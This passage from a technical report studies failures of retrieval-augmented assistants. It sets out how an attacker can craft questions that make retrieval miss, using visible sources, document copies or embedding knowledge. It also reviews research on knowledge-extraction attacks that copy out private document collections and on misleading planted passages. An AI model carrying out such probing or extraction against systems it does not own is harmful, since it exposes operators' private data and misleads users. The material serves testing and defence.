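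Sung and colleagues also tried to identify which tactics make good questions. They used a model of test results in which the chance of a correct answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\beta-\theta)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the player's skill, $\theta$ is the question's difficulty and $\gamma$ is how well the question separates strong players from weak ones. Questions with a high $\gamma$ more often used specialist knowledge, unfamiliar clues or new combinations of familiar ones. But the highest $\gamma$ reported is only 0.193. Skill and difficulty both range from −1 to 1, so even the strongest player would have only a 60% chance on the easiest question. With so little separation between players, the ranking of tactics is weak evidence.

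### Using one reply to write the next question

An attacker can use the sources listed beside an answer the way these writers used their screens. Suppose the handbook assistant answers "What is the deadline for taxi fare claims?" correctly and lists the parking page as a source. The question shares the words "taxi fare claims" with that page, so the attacker removes them and asks, "How late can I ask for the money back for a cab?" If the sources are now about hotel bills and meal allowances, the search has missed the page. The attacker can then try simpler wordings until one sounds natural and the search still misses the page.

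The sources returned for a failed question are useful too. If five pages about hotels and meals crowd out the taxi page, they may also crowd out pages about other small expenses, such as parking meters or bridge tolls. The attacker can ask about those next to find out whether the first miss was isolated or the system often misses small expenses.

If the system doesn't show its sources, the attacker has to infer from the answers which pages it retrieved. If the attacker knows that the hotel page sets a 30-day limit, a reply that gives 30 days for taxi claims suggests that the system used that page. A plain "I couldn't find that" reveals much less.

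### What each piece of knowledge is good for

The table lists what an attacker might know, how to find it out and which questions it suggests.

| Knowledge | How to get it | Questions to try |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Open the assistant and read its description | Table entries, one site's version of a common rule, rare exceptions |
| Some of the documents | Use an employee's copy, a public version or the passages shown as sources | Minor facts on pages about something else, rules that don't name their subject, near-identical pages |
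| Embedding model | Ask 20 questions on one topic and compare the passages with those from known models | Questions that miss on a copy, names that this model confuses |
| Chunk size and overlap | Measure the passages shown, or look up the product's defaults | Rules that a chunk boundary splits |
| Value of k | Count the sources, or look up the default | Counts and lists that need more than k chunks |
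| Keyword search | Ask about rare names, then ask again without the exact words | Rare names if there is none, synonyms if there is |
| Earlier replies | Keep the answers and sources | Other facts that the same wrong pages would crowd out |

Having the documents helps an attacker more than knowing the model's name, which alone gives them nothing to search. An attacker with only the documents can still find facts in awkward places, write questions about them and recognise a wrong answer. Having both is most useful, because the attacker can then test each question before asking it.

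Some of the items that are easier to learn are less certain than they look. A product may list only the sources that the answer cites, so counting them can underestimate k. A passage on the screen may be shorter than the chunk it comes from. For these settings, the product's documentation is often a better guide than its output, although an operator may have changed the defaults.

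## Targeted questions compared with random ones

An attacker who knows something about a system should find more failures than one who asks blindly. Two numbers measure the advantage. The failure rate is the share of questions that the system gets wrong, and the lift is the failure rate of targeted questions divided by that of random ones:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{a/n_T}{b/n_R}$$

Here $a$ of the $n_T$ targeted questions and $b$ of the $n_R$ random ones fail. A lift of 1 means that the attacker's knowledge made no difference. A lift of 10 means that targeted questions fail ten times as often as random ones.

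A high random failure rate limits the lift. If 40% of random questions fail, an attacker whose questions all fail has a lift of only 2.5. A low lift can therefore come from a weak attacker or from a system that often fails on random questions too.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both attackers should ask the same number of questions of the same system, with the same documents and settings. If the informed attacker uses 20 questions to identify the embedding model, those 20 count toward the total. One judge should mark all the answers, preferably without knowing which attacker asked each question.

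Every question should be answerable from the collection, because an unanswerable question can't cause a retrieval miss. Part of RAGProbe's gain over its baseline, for example, came from unanswerable questions.

Failures with the same cause should count as one. Suppose the handbook assistant can't find the page about the Marlow Lane depot. An attacker could ask about the depot's first-aider, opening hours and fire drill, each in ten wordings, and report 30 failures, but the operator would have only one page to fix.

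Finally, the comparison has to state where the random questions come from, because researchers use the word "random" for very different things.

Some random baselines sample questions that users have asked. Most people who open a staff handbook assistant probably want to know about holidays or sick pay, so a random user question usually concerns a well-covered topic. This baseline shows how often ordinary users encounter failures, but it requires the system's logs or a good substitute.

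Some testers choose a chunk at random and write a question about a fact in it. A parking page that hardly anyone reads is then as likely to be chosen as the page on annual leave. These questions probably fail more often than users' questions, which makes the attacker's lift over random questions look smaller.

Researchers who try to copy documents out of a system often send it random text, such as unrelated sentences or strings of words, and record which chunks come back. Unlike a random question, this text has no right answer that the system could fail to find.

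### A worked comparison

Suppose that 5% of users' questions fall in a blind spot where the system fails 30% of the time, and that it fails on 1% of the rest. A random user question then fails with probability

$$0.05\times0.30+0.95\times0.01=0.0245$$

The table shows what different questioners can expect from 200 questions.

| Questions that fall in the blind spot | Failure rate | Expected failures | Lift |
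|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (random) | 2.45% | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 6.8% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 15.5% | 31 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 30% | 60 | 12.2 |

An attacker who guesses right only one time in five still finds nearly three times as many failures as one who asks random questions.

Random questions can also miss the blind spot. Each one has a 1.5% chance (0.05 × 0.30) of failing there, so the chance that 200 of them produce no such failure is $0.985^{200}$, or about 5%. The chance of seeing at most one is about 20%, and a single failure isn't enough to establish a pattern. Smaller blind spots are much easier to miss. If this one held 0.5% of users' questions instead of 5%, 200 random questions would produce no failures there 74% of the time.

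The choice of baseline can greatly change the lift. Suppose the blind spot covers 5% of users' questions but 15% of the facts in the documents, because it consists of obscure pages. Questions about random facts then fail 5.35% of the time. An attacker whose 200 questions all hit the blind spot still gets 60 failures, but the lift against this baseline is 5.6 instead of 12.2.

### How precise 200 questions are

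These are expected numbers, and a real test will give somewhat different ones. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation: if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated would contain the true rate. For 200 questions, Wilson's method gives an interval of 1.1% to 5.7% for five failures and 24% to 37% for 60. The intervals are far apart, so the targeted questions clearly find failures at a higher rate.

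How much better is less certain. To get an approximate 95% interval for the lift, multiply and divide it by

$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac1a-\frac1{n_T}+\frac1b-\frac1{n_R}}\right)$$

With 60 targeted failures and five random ones, this factor is about 2.4, so a measured lift of 12 is compatible with a true lift anywhere from 5 to 29. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from $1/b$, the term for the five random failures, so asking more targeted questions would hardly narrow the interval. If the tester instead asked 2,000 random questions and 49 failed, the interval would shrink to about 9 to 17.

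The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten wordings of one question about Marlow Lane are not independent, and neither are the results of putting one question to ten similar systems.

### From the attacker's failure rate to the users'

Users would meet a failure in only 2.45% of their questions, even though an attacker could get 60 failures from 200 targeted questions and report that the assistant is wrong 30% of the time. To estimate the users' rate from targeted questions, a tester has to weight each group's failure rate by the share of users' questions that fall in that group.

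Take the attacker who hits the blind spot half the time. Of 100 questions inside it, 30 fail, and of 100 outside it, one fails. Users ask a tenth as many blind-spot questions as this attacker does (5% instead of 50%), so each of those questions gets a weight of 0.1. Each of the others gets a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The weighted failure rate is

$$\frac{30\times0.1+1\times1.9}{200}=0.0245$$

which is the rate for random user questions. The calculation needs an estimate of how often users ask about the blind spot, and it needs some questions from outside. The attacker who always hits the blind spot learns nothing about the other 95% of questions, so no weights can turn that attacker's results into a rate for users.

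Reweighting also fails if the attacker picks questions by their outcome. An attacker who tries 5,000 questions on a copy of the system and sends only the 20 for which retrieval fails will see a failure rate near 100%. Reweighting those 20 can't correct this, because the questions that worked on the copy had no chance of being included. The failure rate among all 5,000 would be more informative.

### RAG-TESTER and its baseline

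In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) compare two sets of questions. Their tool writes questions and expected answers from a document, puts the questions to a RAG system and uses a language model to grade the replies. They used 60 PDF files, half from the web and half written by a language model, and generated 50 questions per file. They put these 3,000 questions to 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, for 72,000 runs.

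The tool's questions produced 21,633 failures, a rate of 30.0%. A baseline set of 3,000 questions produced 20,293 failures in the same number of runs, a rate of 28.2%, so the tool found 6.6% more.

The baseline was the tool's own question generator without its three strategies. A language model still wrote the baseline questions from the same documents, so they resemble questions about random facts in those documents and are weak evidence of what users ask. With the strategies, the tool favours passages that score as hard to read, generates questions about things the documents don't contain, and picks passages that no question has used yet.

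Only the tool's set includes unanswerable questions, which breaks one of the conditions for a fair comparison. In one example, the documents didn't cover the functions of the respiratory system, but the language model answered a question about them from its training. That is a real fault, but not a retrieval error. The 6.6% therefore doesn't measure an increase in retrieval misses.

The overall figure also combines opposite results for two groups of models. On OpenAI's models, the tool found 8,880 failures and the baseline 7,132, a lift of 1.25. On open-weight models, the baseline found slightly more, 13,161 against 12,753. The small model Llama 3.2 accounts for this, because it failed on 59% of the baseline questions but only 48% of the tool's. Maiztegui and colleagues explain that almost any question can defeat such a weak model. That would explain why the tool did no better than the baseline,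 but not why it did worse. The model may often have replied that it lacked the information, which is wrong for an ordinary question but correct for an unanswerable one.

The comparison also depends on how accurately the judge marked answers. In a sample of 382 reported failures from both sets, 308 were genuine, a precision of 80.6%. Four larger language models decided which were genuine by vote, and people reviewed only the six cases without a clear result. If precision was the same for both sets, the lift stays at 1.07, but if it was 80.6% for the baseline and 75.6% for the tool, the tool's advantage disappears. The sample also included no answers that the judge had passed, so the number of failures it missed is unknown.

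Some of the questions were poor too. One asked for "a key recommendation" for making conflict forecasts more useful. The system gave a recommendation from the document, but the expected answer was a different one, so the reply counted as a failure.

Another weakness of the set-up, for this report's purposes, is that each document had its own index, so the search never had to pick the right document out of 60. Neither near-identical pages in other documents nor the size of the collection could push the right chunk out of the results.

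The choice of documents affected the failure rate far more than the choice of questions did. Semantic search failed on 37% of the tool's questions about PDFs from the web and 23% of those about PDFs written by a language model. Failure rates for two sets of questions are therefore comparable only if both sets are about the same documents.

### Finding different faults sooner

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, count overlapping failures once. Their measure, chunk coverage, is the share of a collection's chunks that at least one test question retrieves. They took a fixed pool of questions for each of five collections, one of hospital records and four of financial documents, and compared ways of ordering the pool. These included a random order and one in which each new question retrieves chunks that earlier questions did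 not.

The coverage ordering reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as the random one. To see whether it also exposed faults sooner, Kim and colleagues used a standard score from software testing, the average percentage of faults detected:

$$\mathrm{APFD}=1-\frac{F_1+\dots+F_m}{nm}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

The score is $1-\frac{\sum F_i}{nm}+\frac{1}{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ is the number of faults, and $F_i$ is the position of the first question that exposes fault $i$. If ten questions contain two faults, which first appear at the second and sixth questions, the score is $1-8/20+1/20$, or 0.65. The coverage ordering improved this score by 10% to 25% over random ordering. Every ordering finds the same faults by the end of the pool, so the improvement is only in how early they are found.

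Two failures count as one fault if the Jaccard index of their retrieved chunks is above 0.8. This rule is stricter than it looks. The system retrieved three chunks per question, and two sets of three can only have an index of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so failures merge only if they return exactly the same three chunks. Two questions about Marlow Lane that returned two of the same wrong chunks but differed in the third would count as separate faults. Kim and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 give almost the same results, but this offers little reassurance because every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 groups the failures identically.

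The coverage ordering also requires knowing which chunks each question retrieves before choosing it. A tester can find this out with little computation by running the search without the language model, but an outsider would need a copy of the system. The method uses no information about where the system is weak. Its advantage comes from avoiding repetition, which also matters a great deal in document extraction.

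### Random and adaptive queries in document extraction

Researchers who study how attackers copy a collection often test random and adaptive queries on the same system. An adaptive method uses earlier replies to choose its next query. Each query either includes an instruction to repeat the retrieved text or is an innocent-looking question whose answer reveals it.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared three random methods with three adaptive ones in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. They measured coverage as the number of different chunks retrieved, as a percentage of all chunks returned, including repeats. For example, if 200 queries return three chunks each, the total is 600, and 300 different chunks would score 50%. The table gives averages over four collections. The last column shows results when the system drops chunks whose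 similarity to the query is below a threshold.

| Method | How it picks the next query | Coverage | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | A language model writes an arbitrary sentence | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Random tokens | Joins tokens at random | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random embeddings | Builds text whose embedding is close to that of a random Wikipedia sentence | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| IKEA | Asks natural questions, favouring topics close to ones that worked | 24.5 | 31.3 |
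| CopyBreak | Alternates between new subjects and text that would come before or after a known passage | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| DGEA | Builds text whose embedding is far from everything retrieved so far | 60.9 | 24.0 |

The best adaptive method, DGEA, covers 5.2 times as much as random sentences but only 1.07 times as much as random embeddings, so a paper that used only random sentences as its baseline could report a large advantage for adapting. Random sentences do badly because the language model gets the same prompt every time and keeps writing similar sentences.

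With the threshold, DGEA does worse than random embeddings, and IKEA does best. DGEA's queries aren't natural language, so their similarity to real chunks is low and the threshold removes many of the results. DGEA's coverage also drops sharply if the attacker's embedding model differs from the system's. IKEA and CopyBreak each do about as well with either model.

Qi and colleagues then changed all six methods so that each new query had to differ from the earlier ones. Random embeddings rose to 71.8%, above DGEA's 67.2%, and with the threshold they beat IKEA by 36.8% to 36.5%. On these collections, then, an attacker could get the best coverage just by varying the queries, without using the system's replies.

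Adapting can't gain much here, because even random draws would cover most of the handbook. Suppose 400 queries each return five of its 2,000 chunks at random. About 63% of the chunks would turn up at least once. An attacker who never got the same chunk twice would reach 100%, a lift of only 1.6. Real searches return some chunks far more often than others, which leaves more room for improvement, but a small blind spot leaves much more. If the blind spot holds 5% of questions, the lift can be as high as 20.

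### Rankings that change with the system

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six methods with 200 queries each on newer language models. Two are static, meaning they ignore the replies. One sends passages of ordinary web text, and the other sends questions that a language model wrote in advance. The other four are adaptive. DGEA and IKEA appear in the table above, RAG-Thief continues text it has already extracted, and Pirates of the RAG explores keywords from earlier replies. The table shows coverage, measured as before, with GPT-5.1 as the language model.

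| Method | Scientific claims | Medicine | Company email | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (static) | 36.3 | 36.1 | 87.0 | 68.1 |
| Prepared questions (static) | 47.6 | 27.5 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| DGEA | 7.0 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 6.9 |
| IKEA | 14.8 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 67.5 |
| RAG-Thief | 33.7 | 29.2 | 57.6 | 50.4 |
| Pirates of the RAG | 49.0 | 49.0 | 85.7 | 59.6 |

On the email and finance collections, web text covered slightly more than any adaptive method. On the other two, the best adaptive method covered about 1.35 times as much as web text. DGEA came last on every collection, although it came first in the no-threshold tests by Qi and colleagues. It probably did worse here because the attacker doesn't know how the system is configured, including which embedding model it uses.

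An extraction attack succeeds only if the search finds the text and the language model repeats it. Zhang and colleagues found that the amount of text leaked is close to coverage multiplied by the share of queries that make the model repeat something. On company email, Pirates of the RAG extracted 88.3% of the possible maximum from a system using Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8% from one using DeepSeek-V3. Its coverage fell only from 88.4% to 75.4%. The rest of the drop occurred because Gemini repeated text in response to every query, while DeepSeek did so for 12% of them. RAG-Thief's extraction rose from 44.4% with Gemini to 64.4% with DeepSeek, where it ranked first.

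Search design can also shrink the difference between good and bad queries. When Zhang and colleagues added a component that rewrites queries before searching, average coverage went up and varied much less between attacks, probably because the rewriting improved the weak queries. If rewriting also improves awkwardly worded questions, it would reduce the lift of an attacker who relies on wording.

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) chooses queries based on an estimate of what the collection is about. It extracts keywords from the replies, groups them into topics and estimates how common each topic is. It then picks a topic it estimates to be common and adds others that are far from it in the embedding space. A language model turns these topics into candidate questions, and ALDEN sends the one that best combines common topics with novelty.

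Lyu and colleagues tested how ALDEN chooses topics by replacing that step with random selection. Random selection extracted 392 different chunks from medical conversations and 404 from company email. Choosing topics far apart from each other extracted 590 and 595, about 1.5 times as many in both cases. The random version is still partly informed, because it draws from topics that ALDEN collected from earlier replies.

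The paper attributes the gain to more varied queries, but its numbers don't fit this explanation well. On the medical collection, random selection leaked 414 chunks, 95% of them distinct, while picking distant topics leaked 964, only 61% of them distinct. Random selection produced less repetition but extracted far less text. The total of 964 is also puzzling, because the paper's usual set-up of 250 queries with three chunks each can return only 750.

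In a further test, giving ALDEN the true topic distribution instead of its own estimate improved extraction only slightly. Either the estimate is already very good, as Lyu and colleagues conclude, or knowing the exact distribution doesn't help much.

The gap between the same two methods can be large in one study and small in another. Using ChatGPT-4 and the medical conversations, Lyu and colleagues extracted 475 different chunks with Pirates of the RAG and 201 with the method that sends web text, a ratio of 2.4. Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 1.2 using GPT-5.1 and another medical collection.

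*SNAPRAG* takes a passage it has already extracted and replaces words until the passage's embedding is far from those already seen. It computes the embeddings with the attacker's own model and sends the most distant versions first. In tests on five collections of 1,000 documents each, it recovered 69% to 79% of three collections with 2,000 queries each, and 92% and 97% of the other two with 1,000 queries each. Pirates of the RAG came second on two collections and RAG-Thief on the other three. These tests compared SNAPRAG only with other adaptive attacks, so they don't show how much better it is than random text.

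### Reaching a chunk and answering from it

An extraction attack can reach high coverage however many retrieval misses remain. A chunk counts as covered once any query returns it, even if sensible questions about its contents fail to. Suppose an attacker's query about bicycle storage returns the handbook's parking page, which contains the sentence about taxi fares. The page now counts as covered, but an employee who asks how long they have to hand in a taxi receipt still gets the pages on hotels and meals.

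Conversely, a chunk that no query has reached may be easy to find for anyone who asks about its contents. Kim and colleagues therefore say that chunk coverage is designed only to show which parts of a collection the tests have reached, not to detect retrieval faults.

Their results on hospital records do hint at misses, however. A language model looked at chunks that no question had retrieved yet and wrote questions that needed the information in them. Its 1,709 questions together retrieved only 25% of the 2,160 chunks, or about 549. If each question was about a different chunk, at least two thirds of them failed to retrieve that chunk. Some of these may not be true misses, because records of patients with the same illness are much alike, and a question that doesn't identify the patient could fit several of them.

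Extraction can still help an attacker find questions that the search fails to answer, because it supplies the documents. An outsider who recovers 97% of a collection can build the kind of copy described in the previous section and test questions on it. The queries used for extraction count toward the attack's total, however. Against a system with 1,000 documents, SNAPRAG needed about 210 to 1,000 queries to recover half of them. With that many queries, a random questioner in the worked comparison above would have found between 5 and 25 failures.

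### What the evidence implies for simple lookups

None of these studies compares informed questions with random ones on plain factual lookups whose answers are in the collection. RAG-TESTER mixes in unanswerable questions, chunk coverage uses no knowledge of weaknesses, and the extraction studies measure something else. Garra and colleagues used random and one-topic questions, but to test how well an attacker can identify the embedding model.

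Tests that sort questions by type allow a rough estimate of the lift. On the PopQA questions described earlier, the embedding model NV-Embed missed about 10% of those about frequent entities and 45% of those about rare ones. Suppose one user question in ten is about a rare entity and the rest are about frequent ones. The model would miss 13.5% of random user questions, and an attacker who asked only about rare names would have a lift of 3.3. This attacker needs to know only that the system uses dense retrieval. The lift would be smaller if users asked about rare names more often, and keyword search would probably reduce it further.

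An attacker with an exact copy could do better, since nearly every question that misses on the copy will miss on the real system too. The lift could then approach its ceiling of 1/0.135, or 7.4. An attacker with a similar but inexact copy should get a lift somewhere in between, though there is little evidence on where. In the Quizbowl experiment by Wallace and colleagues, questions written against a search engine had a lift of about 1.5 on an unfamiliar neural network, but this is weak evidence because they were difficult trivia questions rather than lookups.

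A tester could measure the lift for lookups with little effort. The random set would combine questions about randomly chosen facts, each with its chunk marked, with real users' questions if the logs are available. People with different levels of knowledge would write the targeted sets: some would know only the subject, others would have the documents, and others a working copy of the system. For every question, the tester would check whether the marked chunk is in the top k. This needs no language model or judge, so it avoids the marking errors that make RAG-TESTER's small difference so hard to interpret. It doesn't need many questions either. If 90 of 200 targeted questions missed and 27 of 200 random ones did, the 95% confidence interval for the lift would run from 2.3 to 4.9.

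## What the system does after a miss, and which repairs help

After a miss, the language model may abstain, guess from the wrong chunks or answer from what it learned in training. The outcome depends on the model, the instructions in the prompt and how much the wrong chunks look like the right one.

### Abstaining, guessing or remembering

Older models mostly guessed when retrieval missed the answer. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question and picked out the questions for which none of the five contained the answer. They had told the models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. On real Google queries, a small Llama 2 model did so for 3% of these questions and answered 96% wrongly. GPT-4o mini abstained on 44%, got 54% wrong and answered 2% correctly from memory. A small Gemma model abstained on 52%, but it also replied "unanswerable"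 to 29% of the questions whose answers were in its passages.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. With insufficient passages, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think this is mainly because the models could already answer those questions without the passages. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the passages supplied one step toward the answer and the model could complete the rest.

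Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. The researchers suspect that any context makes a model more confident. But these rates cover all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable, so part of the fall is an intended effect of retrieval.

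A newer test separates the two effects. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests 27 language models on 1,000 questions about the game Minecraft, using a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. The copy answers 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about later additions to the game, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. These 300 aren't strictly retrieval misses, because the collection lacks the answer, but the model is in the same position as after a miss. For the copper armour question, it receives five related chunks about leather, iron, gold and diamond armour and nothing about copper.

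Without any documents, the models admitted that they lacked the answer to 17% of the 300 questions on average. With five chunks, they admitted this for 56%, denied that the thing in the question existed for about 14%, and attempted an answer for the remaining 30% or so. In one denial, a model replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection. The equivalent for the taxi question is a reply that the handbook sets no deadline.

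The averages hide very large differences between models. These results are with five chunks:

| Model | Admits it lacks the answer, when the wiki has none | Attempts an answer, when the wiki has one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with thinking | 15.6% | 99.9% |
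| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% |

Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting ignorance, although larger ones answered more accurately. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Training one small model to abstain raised its abstention rate from 36% to 89%, but it then attempted only 44% of the questions that the wiki could answer.

The instructions also affect how a model responds to a miss. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the context was insufficient, and made them fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain". When all five passages ranked highly but lacked the answer, a condition very close to a real miss, the models answered at most 3% of the time. The compulsory field probably explains much of the difference from Park and Lee's results.

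The same models did far worse when one of the five passages supported a wrong answer. Setiawan took a passage that answers the question and replaced the right name, date or number with a plausible wrong one. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Ordinary documents can have a similar effect in a query-only attack, where nobody plants anything. Near-copies are better for an attacker than unrelated pages, because another office's near-identical expenses page looks like an answer, while a chunk about hotel bills is recognisably about something else.

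Setiawan also tried asking the model again without the passages and having the system abstain if the two answers conflicted. This cut the answer rate from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it discarded many correct answers and required a second call to the model. The check doesn't help with private facts, because the procedure accepts the answer from the passages when the model has no confident answer of its own.

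Models also abstain when they have the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues found in pilot runs that, in a third of the failures of their own company's product, the system abstained even though the search had fetched the answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen3 model declined to answer 12% of the questions for which it had enough information. A plain "I couldn't find that" is therefore weak evidence of a retrieval miss, unless the interface also shows the sources.

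### A prevented error can still leave the user without an answer

Suppose the operator changes the prompt so that the assistant says it can't find the taxi deadline instead of giving the hotel limit of 30 days. The employee no longer gets a wrong answer, but still doesn't know that the taxi limit is 45 days. The change stops an attacker who wants a false statement, but not one who wants to show that the assistant can't find a rule in its own handbook.

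Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how a single success rate can hide this. They studied defences against planted documents, a different attack, but their way of counting applies to any repair. They compared each question's answer with and without the defence and calculated

$$N=P-J$$

where $P$ is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer and $J$ is the share on which it introduces that answer. On 100 questions with one planted passage each, the undefended system's answers contained the attacker's answer 60 times. A defence called TrustRAG removed it from 20 answers and introduced it in 20 others. A report that counted only prevented attacks would credit the defence with stopping a third of them, but $N$ is zero.

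Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed answers. In 16 of the 20 removals, the defence had prevented a wrong answer. In the 20 new cases, the system gave the attacker's answer as correct only six times; the other 14 responses mentioned it but questioned or rejected it. The raw count therefore understated the defence's benefit, though the defence introduced some errors.

It is still unclear whether the defence preserved correct answers. On 200 ordinary questions with nothing planted, an automatic judge confirmed 87 correct answers without the defence and 29 with it. But the judge gave no clear verdict on 80 answers without the defence and 147 with it, so the true loss could be much smaller. To evaluate a repair for retrieval misses, an operator has to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For private facts, only a repair that brings the right chunk into the prompt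 is likely to increase the number of correct answers.

### Adding keyword search

The most obvious repair for a search that misses the word "taxi" is to run BM25 alongside it. The system then has two ranked lists to merge. It can't simply add the scores, because a cosine similarity is at most 1 while a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Grep All You Need?*, avoids this problem by using only the positions. The usual formula is

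$$\mathrm{RRF}(c)=\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{dense}}(c)}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{BM25}}(c)}$$

where $r$ is a chunk's rank in each list. The constant 60 reduces the difference between neighbouring ranks, so that first place in one list doesn't decide everything. For the taxi question, the ranks might be as follows:

| Chunk | Dense rank | BM25 rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal allowances | 2 | 4 | 0.0318 |
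| Parking page, with the taxi deadline | 6 | 1 | 0.0315 |
| Hotel bills | 1 | 9 | 0.0309 |
| Company card | 3 | 15 | 0.0292 |

The parking page moves from sixth place to second, which is enough to get it into the prompt.

Fusion favours chunks that rank fairly well in both lists, so it can miss an answer that keyword search finds. Suppose the right chunk ranks first in BM25 but too low in the dense list to be fetched from there. Its score is 1/61, and any chunk that ranks 61st or better in both lists scores at least 2/121, which is higher. Five such chunks would push the right one out of the top five. An operator can guard against this by reserving a place or two in the prompt for the best BM25 results.

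The measured gains range from moderate to none. In Anthropic's tests of contextual retrieval, adding BM25 removed about a fifth of the remaining misses. Thakur and colleagues ran their Minecraft questions through six search designs with 12 language models. The averages of the 12 models' results are:

| Search design, five chunks | Admits it lacks the answer | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
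| BM25 | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Dense | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Both, fused | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Both, then a reranker | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Both, with rewritten questions | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Both, with rewriting and a reranker | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Adding BM25 to dense retrieval didn't improve accuracy, but the questions were a poor test of this repair. Thakur and colleagues chose the answerable facts from chunks whose embeddings were close to a short story about a player, and kept a question only if a combined search with a reranker had fetched its answer. This removed most of the questions that the search would miss, which are the ones a repair would have to fix. Each question also came with the story, whose extra words probably hurt BM25 more than dense retrieval, as padding did in Perçin and colleagues' tests.

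Keyword search is likely to help more with rare names, because BM25 does comparatively well on them. In the PopQA tests described earlier, BM25 missed 37% of the questions about rare entities in its first ten passages, and NV-Embed missed 45%. If the two missed independently, both would fail on about 17% of these questions. The real overlap is probably larger, because some questions are hard for any search, but BM25 should still repair many of NV-Embed's misses. It adds little overhead, since it needs only an index of words and no second embedding model.

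### Reranking a longer list

A reranker can make finer distinctions than the first search because it reads the question and the chunk together. It can connect "taxi receipt" with the one relevant sentence on the parking page even when the page's single embedding is mostly about parking. Running it on every chunk would be too slow, so the system typically fetches 20 or more and reranks those.

In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026), reranking the first 20 results raised the ranking score nDCG from 45 to 49 on financial questions and from 46 to 47 on a forum about English, and took at most 2% of the total response time. In the Minecraft tests, adding a reranker to the combined search raised accuracy by 1.4 points. In Anthropic's tests, reranking removed about a third of the misses that remained after adding BM25.

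A reranker that receives the top 20 chunks can move the parking page up from sixth place but not from thirty-fifth. An attacker testing questions on a copy of the system would therefore keep only those for which the right chunk ranks far below the reranker's likely cutoff.

### Keeping a vector for every token

Multi-vector models can match "taxi" in the question to "taxi" on the parking page, even if most of the page is about bicycles. On LIMIT, they did better than single-vector models but worse than BM25.

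Multi-vector search still misses the answers to many ordinary questions. Park and Lee tested ColBERTv2, a multi-vector retriever, on four public test sets, and its top five passages lacked the answer for 24% to 35% of the questions. These rates don't transfer directly to a current product, because the retriever dates from 2022 and Park and Lee counted any passage containing the answer's text as a hit. A synonym or a misspelled name can still cause a miss, since each query token's vector has to match something in the chunk. Multi-vector search also needs more storage, because a hundred-word chunk takes over a hundred vectors instead of one.

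### Fetching more chunks

Raising k is the simplest repair, and for a chunk in sixth place it works at once. Thakur and colleagues tested five values of k with eight language models. These are the averages:

| Chunks fetched (k) | Accuracy on answerable questions | Admits it lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 49.9% |

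Accuracy still rose between five and ten chunks, but by less than two points for twice as much text. The models also became less likely to abstain when they lacked an answer, presumably because a larger set of related chunks is more likely to include something that looks like an answer. Newer models do seem to cope with the extra text. The small model in Muthyam's experiment lost a lot of accuracy when k went from three to five, but none of these eight models did.

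Joren and colleagues found that raising the context limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient passages, and that raising it further to 10,000 added almost nothing. This is weak evidence against a high k, because one of their question sets came with a fixed group of 20 passages and another used only the top five results, so a higher limit often added no passages.

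For a small collection, the operator can go further and put all the documents into every prompt. The handbook's 2,000 chunks come to about 200,000 words, which some current models accept. This eliminates retrieval misses, but the model can still overlook the relevant sentence, and the operator pays for it to process the whole handbook with every question. This isn't possible with millions of chunks.

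A higher k helps most with questions that need many chunks. With k at 10, the search could return all eight office pages on dogs, and the model could count them correctly. Raising k does little when the needed chunk ranks very low, since a chunk that ranks sixtieth is still missed with k at 20.

### Refusing low scores

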